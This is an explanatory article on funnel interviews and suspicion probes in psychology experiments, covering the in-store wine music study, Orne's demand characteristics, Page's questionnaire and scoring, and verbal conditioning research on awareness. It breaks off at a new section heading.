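# Funnel debriefing and suspicion probes: asking participants whether they noticed an influence

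## What are funnel interviews and suspicion probes meant to find out?

Psychologists often hide an experiment's real purpose from participants, and may ask afterwards whether anyone guessed it. A *funnel interview* is a series of questions that start out general and open-ended, then become more specific and reveal more about the study. A *suspicion probe* is one or a few questions about whether the participant doubted the study's stated purpose or suspected deception. *Post-experimental inquiry* is the general term for any questioning after the task about awareness, suspicion or prior knowledge. These interviews come from the psychology laboratory, but researchers who test whether AI systems can persuade people now ask similar questions about conversations with chatbots.

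*The Influence of In-Store Music on Wine Selections* (North, Hargreaves and McKendrick, 1999) describes a two-week experiment in which a supermarket display of French and German wines played French music one day and German music the next. A wire story from the time, The Spokesman-Review's *Study Pairs Wine Type With Music*, reports that each shelf held one wine from each country, at the same price and sweetness, with a flag to mark its origin. It gives sales of 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German on French music days, and 12 French and 22 German on German music days. French wine therefore made up 83% of sales on the French days and 35% on the German days. If the customers on the two kinds of day were otherwise alike, then for roughly half of them the choice between French and German wine depended on the music.

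About half the buyers, 44 people, then agreed to answer a questionnaire. According to *How in-store music increased French wine sales by 330%*, a summary of the study by the consultancy The Decision Lab, the researchers first asked an open question about why the shopper had chosen that wine. They then asked whether the shopper generally preferred French or German wine, how far the music had brought either country to mind, and finally, directly, whether the music had influenced the choice. One of the 44 gave the music as a reason in answer to the open question. Six answered yes to the direct question, which Browne (1997) quoted in *Chardonnay Chauvinism* as "Did the type of music playing influence your choice of wine?"

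North and colleagues took the answers to suggest that customers were unaware of the music's effect on their choices. That is the natural reading, but Vladimir Konecni, a music psychologist quoted in the wire story, pointed out that shoppers might be unaware of the influence or might not want to admit to it. A questionnaire alone can't distinguish the two. The effect itself is also in some doubt, because a later field replication, *In-store selection of wine* (2003), found no significant effect of music on what 435 visitors to a wine store bought. If the music in the first study had no effect, the 38 shoppers who denied its influence were right. One null result in a different shop doesn't prove that the first effect was a fluke, but it is a good reason to treat the wine study as an illustration rather than as evidence about music.

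### Why experimenters ask

Unlike the shoppers, participants in a laboratory know that they are in an experiment, and they spend part of their time there wondering what it is for. The experimenter usually gives them a *cover story*, a false or partial account of the study's purpose. According to *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, a review of the method, a main reason for the deception is that knowing what is being studied may change people's behaviour, and then the result no longer reflects what the experimenter manipulated.

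Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School, gave the classic account of this problem in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). He argued that participants try to work out an experiment's true purpose and then try to help. He called the sum of the cues that convey the hypothesis to them *demand characteristics*. These cues include campus rumour, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the look of the room. The procedure itself can be the strongest cue. For example, anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, can see that the experimenter expects a change.

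Even Orne was surprised by how far people will go to help. In informal pilot work with groups of three or four, his team tried to find a task so pointless that participants would refuse it. They gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do per sheet, took away the person's watch and left. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, participants still carried on for hours when told to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. In the inquiry afterwards, they said they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

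A better-controlled experiment from the same laboratory shows that such cues can produce results by themselves. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had first gone through the trappings of a sensory deprivation study, including release forms and a red panic button. The other group was told they were controls and had no button. Neither was deprived of anything, but 13 of 14 measures differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted, 6 of them significantly at a lenient 10% level. The samples were small, with ten controls, but a combined test across all the measures gave a p-value of .001.

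Orne recommended asking participants what they thought was going on, but he also saw why this tends to fail. Participants know that they are not supposed to know too much, and that the experimenter may have to discard their data if they do. They want their participation to be useful, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose their data either. So the experimenter asks a leading question like "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?", gets the expected no, and neither side pursues it further. Orne called this the *pact of ignorance*. It can arise from simple politeness, without either side lying outright.

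Orne's advice for breaking the pact outlines the funnel interview. The interviewer should start with a very general question about what the experiment was about, ask specific questions only much later, and press participants who say "I don't know" to guess. Ideally, the interviewer should not know how the participant behaved in the task. Orne reported that, under these conditions, the overwhelming majority of students had formed definite hypotheses.

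Many researchers call such an interview "funnel debriefing", but "funnel interview" is clearer, because *debriefing* strictly means telling participants the true purpose of a study at its end. In a funnel interview, participants give information to the experimenter, and this normally has to happen before the debriefing. Once the experimenter has explained that the music was there to sell wine, a shopper's statement that she suspected as much is very weak evidence that she did.

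### Noticing what?

The question "Did they notice?" needs to specify what they noticed, because a participant might be aware of at least five things. The wine aisle example includes an instance of each.

| What a person may be aware of | What a shopper with that awareness would know |
| --- | --- |
| The stimulus | Accordion music is playing |
| The link between events (*contingency awareness*) | The music changes from day to day, French on one and German on the next |
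| The expected response (*demand awareness*) | Someone expects French music to make people buy French wine |
| An intent to deceive | The people browsing nearby are researchers, and nobody has mentioned why the music is on |
| The effect on oneself (*influence awareness*) | "With different music I might have picked up a different bottle" |

A person can easily have one of these kinds of awareness without another. According to the Decision Lab, most of the 44 respondents agreed that the music had made them think of France or Germany. Yet nearly all of them had left it out when they explained their choice, and most went on to deny that it had influenced them. No one who visited only once could have had contingency awareness, however closely they listened, because the pattern ran across days.

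People can also suspect an attempt to influence them, or report that it worked, when it had no effect. A cynical shopper might assume that the store plays accordion music to sell French wine, and then buy the same bottle as every week. That shopper suspects an intent, has perhaps guessed the expected response, and would be correct to report no influence. Another shopper, who always buys French wine, might find the idea charming and answer yes to the last question, though the music made no difference.

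Demand awareness means knowing the expected response *before* responding, so judging it requires particular attention to timing. At the shelf, shoppers saw no experimenter whose wishes they could guess. By the end of the questionnaire, the researchers had mentioned the music twice, and an alert respondent could probably have stated the hypothesis. That knowledge came too late to affect the purchase, but it could still affect the answers.

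Konecni suspected that the sales figures arose because shoppers who heard French music thought there was a promotion on French wine, which usually means low prices. North conceded that this was plausible. Such a shopper consciously infers a low price from the music and buys the bottle for that reason. If asked why she bought it, she says that it was good value. If asked whether the music influenced her, she may well say no, because she thinks the price did, even though she would not have thought of the price without the music. Whether she was "aware of the influence" depends on how many steps of the causal chain she must recognise, and a yes-or-no question leaves her to decide that.

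The word "unconscious" blurs these distinctions further. People use it for a stimulus that never registered and also for an effect that the person failed to trace to a stimulus they heard perfectly well. Winkielman and Schooler (2011) draw a separate distinction between two kinds of mental state. Some states can't be reported even by an attentive person who is trying hard to be accurate. Others are conscious but lack meta-awareness, which means the person is in the state without explicitly thinking that they are. Winkielman and Schooler warn that researchers sometimes mistake the second kind for unconscious states. A shopper could hear the accordion and feel vaguely in the mood for something French, but never think "this music is making me want French wine". When the researcher then asks, she has no such thought to remember. Her "no" would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that nothing about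 the influence had been conscious.

### Two opposite uses of the same answer

Most laboratory experimenters want to know how a manipulation affects people who believe the cover story, and a participant who has seen through it may be responding to the hypothesis instead. In an example from Orne's research on hypnosis, the predicted effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis, so an experimenter who never asked would have credited the effect to the wrong cause. Orne also thought that cues worked best when they conveyed the experiment's purpose without being obvious, and that participants who became fully conscious of the purpose tended to try so hard to be honest that they could bias the data against the hypothesis. Yet *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) found that most experiments published in two leading journals did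 not mention checking for this awareness.

In the wine study, the answers serve a different purpose, because at least half of the finding is that shoppers didn't notice the influence. The sales show that there was an influence, and the questionnaire is supposed to show that it was covert. If all 44 shoppers had said they bought French wine because of the accordion, the sales figures would be the same, but the study would be much less interesting.

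In both uses, researchers hope participants will say they did not notice the influence. In the first, a report of noticing counts against the result, and a "no" keeps the participant in the sample. In the second, a "no" is part of the result and supports the main claim. The pact of ignorance therefore favors a "no" in both, and a researcher who wants to show that an influence was covert has, if anything, more reason to ask one vague question and stop.

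### Two ways to be wrong

The answers can be wrong in two ways. In *missed awareness*, a participant noticed the influence but does not report it, perhaps because the question was too vague, or because they forgot or preferred not to say. In a *false report*, a participant says they noticed the influence when they did not. They may do this out of politeness or a wish to seem hard to fool. They may also work out during the interview what the session must have been about and mistake that conclusion for a memory.

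Orne took seriously the possibility that participants infer the hypothesis from their own behaviour in the task. He and Henry Riecken had independently proposed a way to check this, the *pre-experimental inquiry*. The experimenter shows the materials and explains the procedure to people from the same population as the participants, then asks what they think the experiment is trying to prove, without having them do the task. If they guess the hypothesis, people can infer it from the procedure alone.

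Two rates describe how well a question avoids these errors. The *hit rate* is the share of people who noticed something whom the question correctly identifies. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of people with nothing to notice who report noticing something. Both rates apply only to a particular question about a particular object of awareness. For example, "Did you hear any music?" might have an excellent hit rate for awareness of the music but be useless for detecting awareness of its influence.

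Without these two rates, a raw count of people who say they noticed is very hard to interpret. Suppose that a share *p* of the participants really noticed, that the question has hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, and that people who missed the manipulation give false reports as often as people who had nothing to notice. The share who report noticing is then

R = p × H + (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges (as long as *H* is larger than *F*) to

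p = (R − F) / (H − F).

In the wine study, R was 6 out of 44, or about 14%. With a perfect question (*H* = 1, *F* = 0), 14% is also the share who noticed the influence. If the question catches only half of those who noticed and produces no false alarms, the true share is 27%. If it also has a 10% false-alarm rate, the true share is 9%. If 14% of shoppers would say yes whatever was playing, the six answers are consistent with nobody having noticed the influence.

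These figures for *H* and *F* don't come from data; they only show how much the conclusions depend on the two rates. To estimate the false-alarm rate, North and colleagues would have had to ask shoppers the same question on days when the music favoured neither country, but they alternated only between French and German music. The hit rate is harder to estimate because the experimenter has to know from some other source who really noticed. One way is to tell some participants the secret beforehand and then count how many admit knowing it.

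## How is a funnel interview built, asked and scored?

*Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment* (Page, 1969) includes a complete funnel interview, with 17 written questions and the rules for scoring the answers. Later researchers modelled their own interviews on it, so it is a useful example to examine in detail.

### The experiment behind the questions

Monte Page, a psychologist at the University of Nebraska, doubted a finding by Arthur and Carolyn Staats. Their 1958 paper, *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning*, reported that repeatedly presenting a name next to pleasant or unpleasant words could change how students felt about it. This would be *classical conditioning*, in which something neutral comes to evoke a reaction because it keeps occurring with something that already evokes it.

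The students thought their task was to learn two lists at once. Six names appeared repeatedly on a screen, and about a second after each one the experimenter read out a word for the students to repeat. One group always heard pleasant words after "Tom" and unpleasant words after "Bill", and another group heard the reverse. Everyone then rated the names from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant). "Bill" averaged 1.79 in the group that had heard pleasant words after it and 4.12 in the other group.

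Staats and Staats concluded that this had happened without the students' awareness. Their only check was to ask students at the end to write down any thoughts about the experiment, especially its purpose. Across this experiment and a similar one with national names, they dropped the 17 of 93 students whose answers showed they knew of a pairing.

Page had interviewed participants in an earlier experiment of this type. One woman told him that Bill was her husband's name and she didn't really dislike it, but "for purposes of this experiment, I marked Bill bad." She had worked out what the experimenter wanted and gone along with it. If enough students did the same, the supposed conditioning was just cooperation.

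Two earlier studies had found that the effect was strongly related to whether students could state the pairing afterwards, but neither had established whether the awareness or the effect came first. Students might have noticed the pairing and then rated the names accordingly. Or the procedure might have conditioned them, and they worked out the pairing later, when someone asked. Page therefore needed to ask when each student had noticed the pairing, as well as what they had noticed.

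He repeated the procedure with 288 introductory psychology students, using the nonsense syllables "yof" and "wuh" and some filler syllables. Each syllable appeared 18 times. Half the groups heard pleasant words with "yof" and unpleasant words with "wuh", and the other half heard the opposite. After rating the syllables, the students took a surprise test in which they wrote down the spoken words they could remember for each syllable, and then they got the questionnaire.

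### What the 17 questions do

The table groups Page's questions by purpose. The right-hand column lists what a student could learn from the wording alone.

| Questions | What Page asked about | What the wording gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | The purpose of the experiment, and whether the student ever suspected a different one | The stated purpose may be false |
| 3–5 | Any relationship between the syllables and the spoken words, and when the student noticed it | There may have been a relationship |
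| 6–7 | What the rating scales seemed to be for at the time, and how the student chose the ratings | The scales may have had another purpose |
| 8–9 | Whether the experimenter expected certain ratings, and when the student realised this | The experimenter may have expected something |
| 10–12 | Which syllable went with travel words, with pleasant words and with unpleasant words | The type of word mattered |
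| 13 | Whether the student was aware of the pairing, which the question states, and of any effect on the ratings | The whole manipulation |
| 14–17 | Whether the student cooperated or resisted, other comments, earlier psychology courses and knowledge of conditioning | Conditioning may be relevant |

A student who mentions the pairing in answer to question 1 has had no help. By question 13, anyone can agree that "yof" went with pleasant words, because the question contains that information. The earlier a student mentions the pairing, the stronger the evidence that they were aware of it before the interview. Page didn't use question 13 when he decided who had known about the pairing.

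Each question had its own sheet in a small booklet. Page gives no reason for this, but on a single sheet, a student could read question 11 before answering question 1 and learn that pleasant words had something to do with the purpose. Separate sheets make it more likely that the early answers are unprompted, provided that students don't leaf ahead or go back and revise their answers. A web survey can prevent both by showing one question at a time without a back button.

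Several of the questions are about timing. In question 4, students said whether they had been aware of the relationship during the experiment or had thought of it while filling in the questionnaire. In question 5, they picked a moment from a list that ran from "right away" to the surprise test. Question 9 and the follow-ups to questions 10, 11 and 12 also separate what students knew at the time from what they thought of later.

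Questions 6 to 9 deal with demand awareness. Page first asked what the rating scales had seemed to be for and how the student had decided on the ratings. He then raised the possibility that the experimenter had expected something. A student like the woman who marked Bill bad had two chances to explain herself before that hint.

Questions 11 and 12 count most in the scoring. The student had to name the syllable, mark a scale from "guessing" to "certain", and say whether they had known this during the experiment or thought of it since. The certainty scale is there because a guess is often right. With four syllables on the list, as in Page's easiest condition, a random pick has a 25% chance of being correct.

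Question 10 has the same format but asks about travel words. Page mentions no travel words and describes the other spoken words only as neutral, so the question looks like a decoy. If it is, students who confidently named a syllable for travel words would show how readily they claim to have noticed things that weren't there. Page doesn't report the answers.

Page's questionnaire opened with instructions meant to encourage students to be honest and to release them from the demands of the experiment. He meant this to counter the pact of ignorance that Orne had described. Page also thought that people were unlikely to report demand awareness unless an experimenter asked them specifically and carefully, and that brief or vague questions would produce errors in both directions.

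### Scoring the answers

Two judges independently read each booklet and rated the student's contingency awareness and demand awareness, each on a four-point scale: clearly aware (1), probably aware (2), probably unaware (3) or clearly unaware (4).

For contingency awareness, the judges considered questions 1 to 12 as a whole but focused on 11 and 12. To count as aware, a student had to answer at least one of those two correctly and with reasonable certainty, and claim to have known the answer during the learning task.

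Page counted students as demand aware only if they said they had known, before rating the syllables, how the experimenter expected them to rate them. He also required contingency awareness, reasoning that nobody could know the correct expectation without knowing the pairing. This rule excluded several students who felt that the experimenter expected something but didn't know what. Some others didn't count as demand aware because they realised what he expected too late for it to affect their ratings.

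Here are two invented sets of answers from students who heard pleasant words with "yof" and unpleasant words with "wuh".

| Question | Ruth | Dan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purpose? | "Learning two lists, and maybe whether the words rub off on the syllables" | "Learning two lists at the same time" |
| 3. Notice any relationship? | "Yes, yof came with nice words" | "Not that I remember" |
| 4–5. When? | "During it, about halfway through" | (blank) |
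| 6. Purpose of the scales? | "To see if I'd caught on that yof was the good one" | "To see if we learn words better when we like them" |
| 8–9. Expected ratings? When did you realise? | "Yof pleasant, wuh unpleasant. I knew as soon as I saw the scales" | "Maybe we were meant to like some more than others? I only thought of that now" |
| 11. Which syllable went with pleasant words? | "Yof"; certain; knew it during the experiment | "Yof"; almost certain; "it came to me when I read the question" |
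| 12. Which went with unpleasant words? | "Wuh"; certain; knew it during the experiment | "Wuh"; mostly guessing; thought of it since |

Ruth gets a 1 for contingency awareness because she names the pairing with certainty and says she noticed it during the learning task. She also gets a 1 for demand awareness because she knew what the experimenter expected when she began rating the syllables. If she had written in question 9 that she realized this only after finishing the ratings, she would still count as contingency aware but not as demand aware.

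Dan gets a 4 for contingency awareness, which also settles how he is classified for demand awareness. He names "yof" correctly and is almost certain of it, so a simple memory question would have classed him as aware. Presumably he had remembered some of the pleasant words along with the syllable and connected them when question 11 prompted him to. Page's rules separate him from Ruth only by when each of them reports having the insight, so the classification depends on people remembering that timing correctly, which is hard.

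### How well the judges agreed

The two judges' ratings correlated at r = .96 for contingency awareness and r = .91 for demand awareness. When Page reduced the four-point scale to aware or unaware, the judges disagreed about 5 of the 288 students on contingency awareness (98% agreement) and about 20 on demand awareness (93% agreement).

Raw agreement makes judges look better than they are when most cases fall in one category, because two people who both say "unaware" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

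κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Page's figures imply that about 111 students were contingency aware and 93 were demand aware. If both judges used the categories in roughly those proportions, chance agreement would be about 53% and 56%, and kappa comes out at about .96 for contingency awareness and .84 for demand awareness. Both values are high, but it was clearly harder to judge whether a student had known the expectation than whether they had known the pairing.

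High agreement only shows that different people reading the same booklet reach the same verdict. If Dan had noticed the pairing during the task but preferred not to admit it, both judges would still have marked him as clearly unaware.

### What Page found

Page gave each student a conditioning score, the difference between the ratings of the two critical syllables. In the form used here, 0 means no conditioning, and +6 means that the student put the two syllables at opposite ends of the scale in the predicted direction. The average over all students was 1.37, so he had reproduced the effect. He then compared students by what they had known:

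- Students who were unaware of the pairing averaged −0.02.
- The 18 students who knew the pairing but not the expectation averaged 0.11.
- Students who knew both averaged 4.6.

More than half of the students who knew what the experimenter expected and cooperated had the maximum score of 6, compared with only two of the unaware students. Seven students said they had known the expectation but resisted it, and they showed no conditioning.

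Page counts 195 students as unaware of the expectation. Subtracting them and the 7 resisters from the total of 288 leaves 86 who knew and cooperated. If 4.6 is the average for these 86, they account for the entire effect, since 86 × 4.6 / 288 = 1.37. The modest overall average would then come from about three in ten students who became much fonder of "yof", while the rest didn't change at all.

I find this pattern hard to reconcile with conditioning without awareness. The pattern also has support from evidence other than the students' self-reports. On the surprise test, students who had learned the pairing could list many pleasant or unpleasant words for the right syllable, and their results closely matched the judges' verdicts. Adding filler syllables made the pairing harder to spot without changing how many times students encountered it, and the average conditioning score fell from 1.77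 with 2 fillers to 0.66 with 10. Students Page tested late in the semester also showed about twice as much conditioning (1.80) as those he tested in its first two weeks (0.94), which makes sense if a psychology course helps people guess what psychologists want.

The claim that demand awareness matters more than contingency awareness has weaker support. It depends heavily on the 18 students who knew the pairing but not the expectation, and the judges disagreed about the demand awareness of 20 students, more than the number in that group. Page calls the judges independent but doesn't say whether they knew the students' ratings. Even a judge who hadn't seen the ratings could learn much about them from question 7, in which students explained how they chose them. A judge who reads that a student put "yof" at the far end of the scale may more readily decide that the student knew what the experimenter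 wanted. Staats also objected that questions like Page's can produce the awareness they are meant to detect.

An earlier study by Insko and Oakes found that demand awareness added nothing to contingency awareness. They used a simpler oral interview and scored demand awareness by degree, according to how clearly participants expressed it. Page thought this confused awareness with eloquence, because a student may know exactly what the experimenter wants and still describe it badly. He treated awareness as something a person either has or lacks, but left open which assumption was right. He printed his whole questionnaire partly because he suspected that the two studies had different results because their questions and scoring differed.

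### The funnel in priming research

Page's method spread to research on *priming*, in which experimenters use words or pictures to bring an idea to mind and then look for its effect on behaviour. In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students unscramble sentences, some of which contained words related to old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle". Students who had seen those words then took about a second longer to walk 9.75 metres down the corridor. To check for awareness, the experimenters gave the sentences to 19 other students and then held a funnel interview modelled on Page's. The questions began with the purpose of the study and ended with whether the student had noticed any connection with age. Only one student showed any awareness of the connection, and that student couldn't say how it might have affected behaviour.

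Probably only about half of the 19 students had anything to notice, because the experimenters had randomly assigned them to either the old-age words or neutral words. One aware student out of nine or ten is still a low rate, but with so few people, a fairly large share of participants in the main experiment could have been aware.

It is also unclear what the other 18 were unaware of. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the walking experiment in *Behavioral Priming* and asked separately about the words, the participant's own walking speed, and any link between the two. The questions about the words included a forced choice among pictures of four kinds of people, one of whom was elderly. A person who noticed nothing has a 25% chance of picking that picture, so one correct choice is weak evidence that the person noticed anything. But the experimenters could also compare groups, and only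 the group that had seen the old-age words chose the elderly person more often than chance.

*The Mind in the Middle* (Bargh and Chartrand, 2014; first edition 2000) is a practical guide to the field's methods. *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion* (Wessler and Hansen, 2017) used a written funnel based on the first edition. In a pilot study, participants read about a student who spent her time either studying or socialising, then sorted words in a supposedly unrelated task. Wessler and Hansen had committed in advance to excluding anyone who reported any suspicion that the first task had influenced their behaviour in the second. Of the 67 participants, 23 did, far more than Wessler and Hansen expected.

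Many of their participants wrote that they had thought of the connection only when they reached the question about it. Such people count as unaware under Page's rules, like Dan, but as aware under the rule Wessler and Hansen had registered, which required only a suspicion, whenever it arose. So two laboratories could collect identical answers and report very different rates of awareness.

### Turning answers into a score

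Some researchers use a fixed scale instead of judges. Olyff and Bazan (2023), in *People solve rebuses unwittingly*, showed French speakers pairs of pictures whose names combine into a new word. For example, a peacock (*paon*) and earth (*terre*) together sound like *panthère*, "panther". Participants then saw a related word, such as "feline", and wrote down six associations. The researchers tested whether the pictures made people who hadn't noticed the wordplay more likely to write "panther".

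Their funnel has five steps, and the score from 0 to 8 reflects how much help a person needed:

1. Did you notice anything about the pairs of images? A correct example scores 0, and a correct description without an example scores 1.
2. What can you tell us about these two images? Here an example scores 2 and a description 3.
3. The pairs were word plays. Can you give an example? People who can are asked when they understood the principle. They score 4 if it was during the task and 5 if it was only thanks to this explanation.
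4. The word plays were based on the names of the images. An example now scores 6.
5. Can you solve this one? A correct solution scores 7, and people who still can't solve it score 8.

Scoring stops at the first success, and a score of 5 or more counts as naive. In the first experiment, 436 of 788 participants (55%) were naive. The naive participants averaged 7.0 and the others 0.9, which means few people can have scored near the cut-off. That fits Page's view that people mostly either know or don't, at least for a puzzle with a definite solution.

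A scale like this is easy to apply consistently, but its cut-off can misclassify people who notice the trick late. Step 2 presents a new pair of pictures, and an alert person might first see the trick there. The scale counts that person as having known, because Olyff and Bazan ask about timing only at step 3. This error is sensible for their purpose, since they wanted a sample in which nobody had solved the puzzles deliberately. In a study of how many people notice wordplay, however, it could make the estimate too high.

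Bräscher and Witthöft (2019), in *Behavioral and electrodermal data on implicit nocebo conditioning*, used a shorter funnel with 48 people who received mild electric shocks while looking at abstract figures. Stronger shocks came with symmetrical figures for half the participants and with asymmetrical figures for the rest. After an open question about the study's purpose, participants said whether the figures were related to shock strength and, if so, how. They then agreed or disagreed with four statements, for example that stronger shocks usually followed symmetrical figures. The awareness index was the number of correct answers to the five yes-or-no questions.

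This index is flawed because its four statements amount to one question. Someone who guesses that symmetry meant stronger shocks, and answers consistently, gets all four right or all four wrong. If they also answer "yes" to the first question, they score either five or one, with an even chance of each. Someone who denies every relationship scores two. A perfect score may therefore come from a person who noticed nothing, and there is no certainty rating to reveal the guess.

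### Spoken interviews and raters

In a face-to-face interview, the next question can depend on the last answer. Labhardt, McKillop and colleagues (2025), in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, invited 13 students to a party, supposedly to test a room with interactive screens. Actors among the guests played out the warning signs of a sexual assault. A man pressed drinks on a woman, followed her around and went after her when she left. Six interviewers then questioned the students separately, first asking what they had thought of the event and what had been good or bad about it.

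If a student then raised concerns unprompted, the interviewer asked what had worried them and whether they had acted on it. If a student didn't mention the incident, the interviewer said there had been concerns about uncomfortable or awkward behaviour in the room and asked whether the student had noticed it. Some then recalled it, and others still said no. Interviewers also asked students who had intervened directly or gone to find the lead researcher what had made them act. The interviewer revealed the deception only after these questions.

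Branching keeps the interviewer from prompting people who don't need it, and it separates concerns that students volunteered from those they raised after a hint. But the hint is strong, because it presupposes that something awkward happened. The interviewers had also watched the party on video, concentrating on the students they would later question. This helped them ask about specific behaviour, but it goes against Orne's advice that the interviewer should not know what the participant did.

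The branches sort students by whether they noticed the man's behaviour, but the interview schedule contains no direct question before the disclosure about whether they suspected that he was an actor. Labhardt and colleagues report that the students remained unaware of the deception until then, but the evidence for this seems to be mostly that nobody brought it up.

Chen, Lobbestael and colleagues (2026), in *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, also relied on what people volunteered, but scored it more formally. A condescending actor, posing as another participant, irritated each student during a set of partly unsolvable word puzzles. The student then played a game against this person in which the winner of each round supposedly blasted the loser with noise. In the interview, the experimenters asked what the student thought the study was about, what they thought of the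 other participant and the noise game, and how much they liked the other participant.

None of these questions hints that the other participant might be an actor. This makes a false report less likely, because a student has to come up with the idea without help. However, students who had doubts but were too polite to mention them will be counted as believers. The questions form the top half of a funnel, without the specific questions at the bottom.

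Four raters read the transcripts and scored each student 0 (not suspicious), 1 (potentially suspicious) or 2 (highly suspicious). The majority decided, and a fifth rater broke ties. Chen and colleagues had planned to exclude only the highly suspicious students, which removed 28 of the 181 recruits. Two more students had believed in the other participant but already knew the noise game. The researchers dropped them from the analysis of that game alone, which is a sensible way to treat someone who has seen through only part of a study.

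A majority vote protects against one eccentric rater, but it doesn't make the middle category clearer, and the size of the final sample depends on whether the people in that category are excluded. "The other guy was a bit weird" could be scored 0 or 1, and if a 1 were enough for exclusion, the score would decide whether the student's data counted. Raters need written examples for such borderline answers, and readers need the number of disagreements as well as the final scores.

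### What the label covers

Some studies use the term "funnel debriefing" for a much simpler procedure. Ma, Maresh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural responses to conflicting self- and partner-directed feedback*, scanned the brains of people in romantic relationships while showing them feedback, all of it made up, about whether strangers found them and their partners likable. The "funnel debriefing procedure" consisted of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how far participants had felt that the feedback was based on the couple's photos and one for how far they had felt that it came from other participants in the study. Both ratings averaged 3.6.

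Ma and colleagues could use these ratings to check whether their brain results held up after accounting for how much people had believed the story. But the procedure has no open question and doesn't move from general to specific, and both items state the cover story in a way that invites doubt about it. A 3 might come from someone who had been suspicious throughout, or from someone who had never questioned the feedback until they read the items. A reader who sees only "funnel debriefing" in a methods section can't tell whether participants answered something like Page's 17 questions or just rated two statements.

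## Why do detailed questions find more awareness than open ones?

To answer a question like "Did you notice anything?", a person has to work out what kind of thing the experimenter means, remember it without help, and decide that it is certain enough to mention. Specific questions remove much of that work. Several times, psychologists have reported that people learned or chose something without awareness, and other researchers then asked more detailed questions and found that many participants knew more than they had said in answer to open ones. However, a detailed enough question may also turn up knowledge that had nothing to do with what people did.

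### Nineteen questions instead of four

In 1955, Joel Greenspoon asked 75 students to say words in any order. He said "mmm-hmm" to some of them after every plural noun, and those students produced more plural nouns than students who got no response. He then asked four questions and dropped the ten students who had spotted the connection. The others had apparently learned what he approved of without knowing it.

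*The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* (Maxwell, 1970) reviews the experiments that followed. Many researchers used a task by Charles Taffel, in which participants made up sentences beginning with one of six pronouns and the experimenter said "good" after "I" or "we". Researchers who used brief interviews found hardly anyone who was aware of this. Leonard Krasner reviewed 31 studies in 1958, and more than half reported no aware participants.

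Saul Levin suspected that the interviews were too insensitive to detect awareness. In 1961 he ran a version of the sentence task, asked 19 questions afterwards, and scored the first four separately to see what a brief interview would have found.

| | After 4 questions | After all 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants judged aware | 3 of 60 (5%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Learning among those still judged unaware | Significantly more than controls | No different from controls |

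The 16 people who revealed their awareness only when asked the later questions had learned significantly more than those who never revealed any. If Levin had stopped after four questions, he would have counted these 16 as unaware and reported learning without awareness.

One result didn't fit. Some of the people who still seemed unaware after 19 questions hadn't even noticed that the experimenter said "good", and their learning did not differ significantly from that of the aware participants. Levin thought this might be learning without awareness after all. But only 41 people still seemed unaware after the long interview, and this subgroup was only some of them. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they learned as much as the aware participants.

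Charles Spielberger and two colleagues then tested 61 male students with the sentence task and another long interview. Students who could say what earned the "good" learned to use the rewarded pronouns, especially if they had wanted to hear the word, while the others showed no learning.

Critics objected that a long interview might lead people to the answer. Suppose a woman has started saying "we" more often without noticing. When the interviewer asks about her sentences, she thinks back over them, sees the pattern and reports it. She then counts as both a good learner and an aware one, although she only became aware during the interview. If this happened often, Levin's table would look the same even if awareness had played no part in the learning.

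To get around this, Douglas DeNike had participants write down their thoughts during the experiment. He rewarded nouns that referred to people, and only participants whose notes connected those nouns with the reward improved. Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel (1969), in *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, replaced the interview with an objective test of awareness and also found improvement only among aware participants. The pattern is therefore unlikely to result from long interviews. People may still have improved a little first and then worked out the rule from their own improvement.

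### The wrong rule and the right answer

Don Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment, and not one student could say that plural nouns earned the "mmm-hmm", so by the usual standard nobody was aware. But many students had ideas about what the experimenter wanted. Dixon (1966), in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*, reports that 34 students thought he was studying their associations, and 11 of them also thought he said "mmm-hmm" when they stayed within one category. These 11 showed a strong effect, students with only the general idea showed a moderate one, and students with no hypothesis did no better than controls.

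A student might say "apples", hear "mmm-hmm" and decide to stick to fruit. If she goes on to "pears" and "plums", which are also plural, the experimenter keeps approving. Her rule is wrong, but following it produces the right answers. Researchers called such an idea a *correlated hypothesis*. To check that continuing a series was linked to saying plurals, Dulany gave a word association test with no "mmm-hmm". Students who meant to continue in a series were more likely to follow one plural noun with another than students who meant to change category.

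If the interviewer asks this student whether plural nouns had anything to do with the "mmm-hmm", she will truthfully say no, however detailed the question. Her answer shows only that she doesn't describe what happened the way the experimenter does. The interviewer can find the knowledge that guided her only by asking what she thought she was supposed to do.

Dulany later separated three things that a participant might report: what earned the approval, what the experimenter wanted, and what the participant intended to do. These reports correlated with performance at .36, .57 and .71, respectively. The correlations fit the idea that people's intentions produced their answers, and that their beliefs about the experiment mattered mainly by shaping those intentions. They also fit the critics' view, because people can infer an intention from their own behaviour more easily than they can infer the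 experimenter's rule.

Spielberger and DeNike repeated Greenspoon's experiment with 32 students and dropped everyone with a partly correct hypothesis. The remaining students did not differ from controls. Spielberger and DeNike also pointed out that the number of plural nouns had fallen over time in both of Greenspoon's original groups. His "mmm-hmm" group may have contained people who used more plurals from the start, in which case there was no learning for awareness to explain.

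### What card players know

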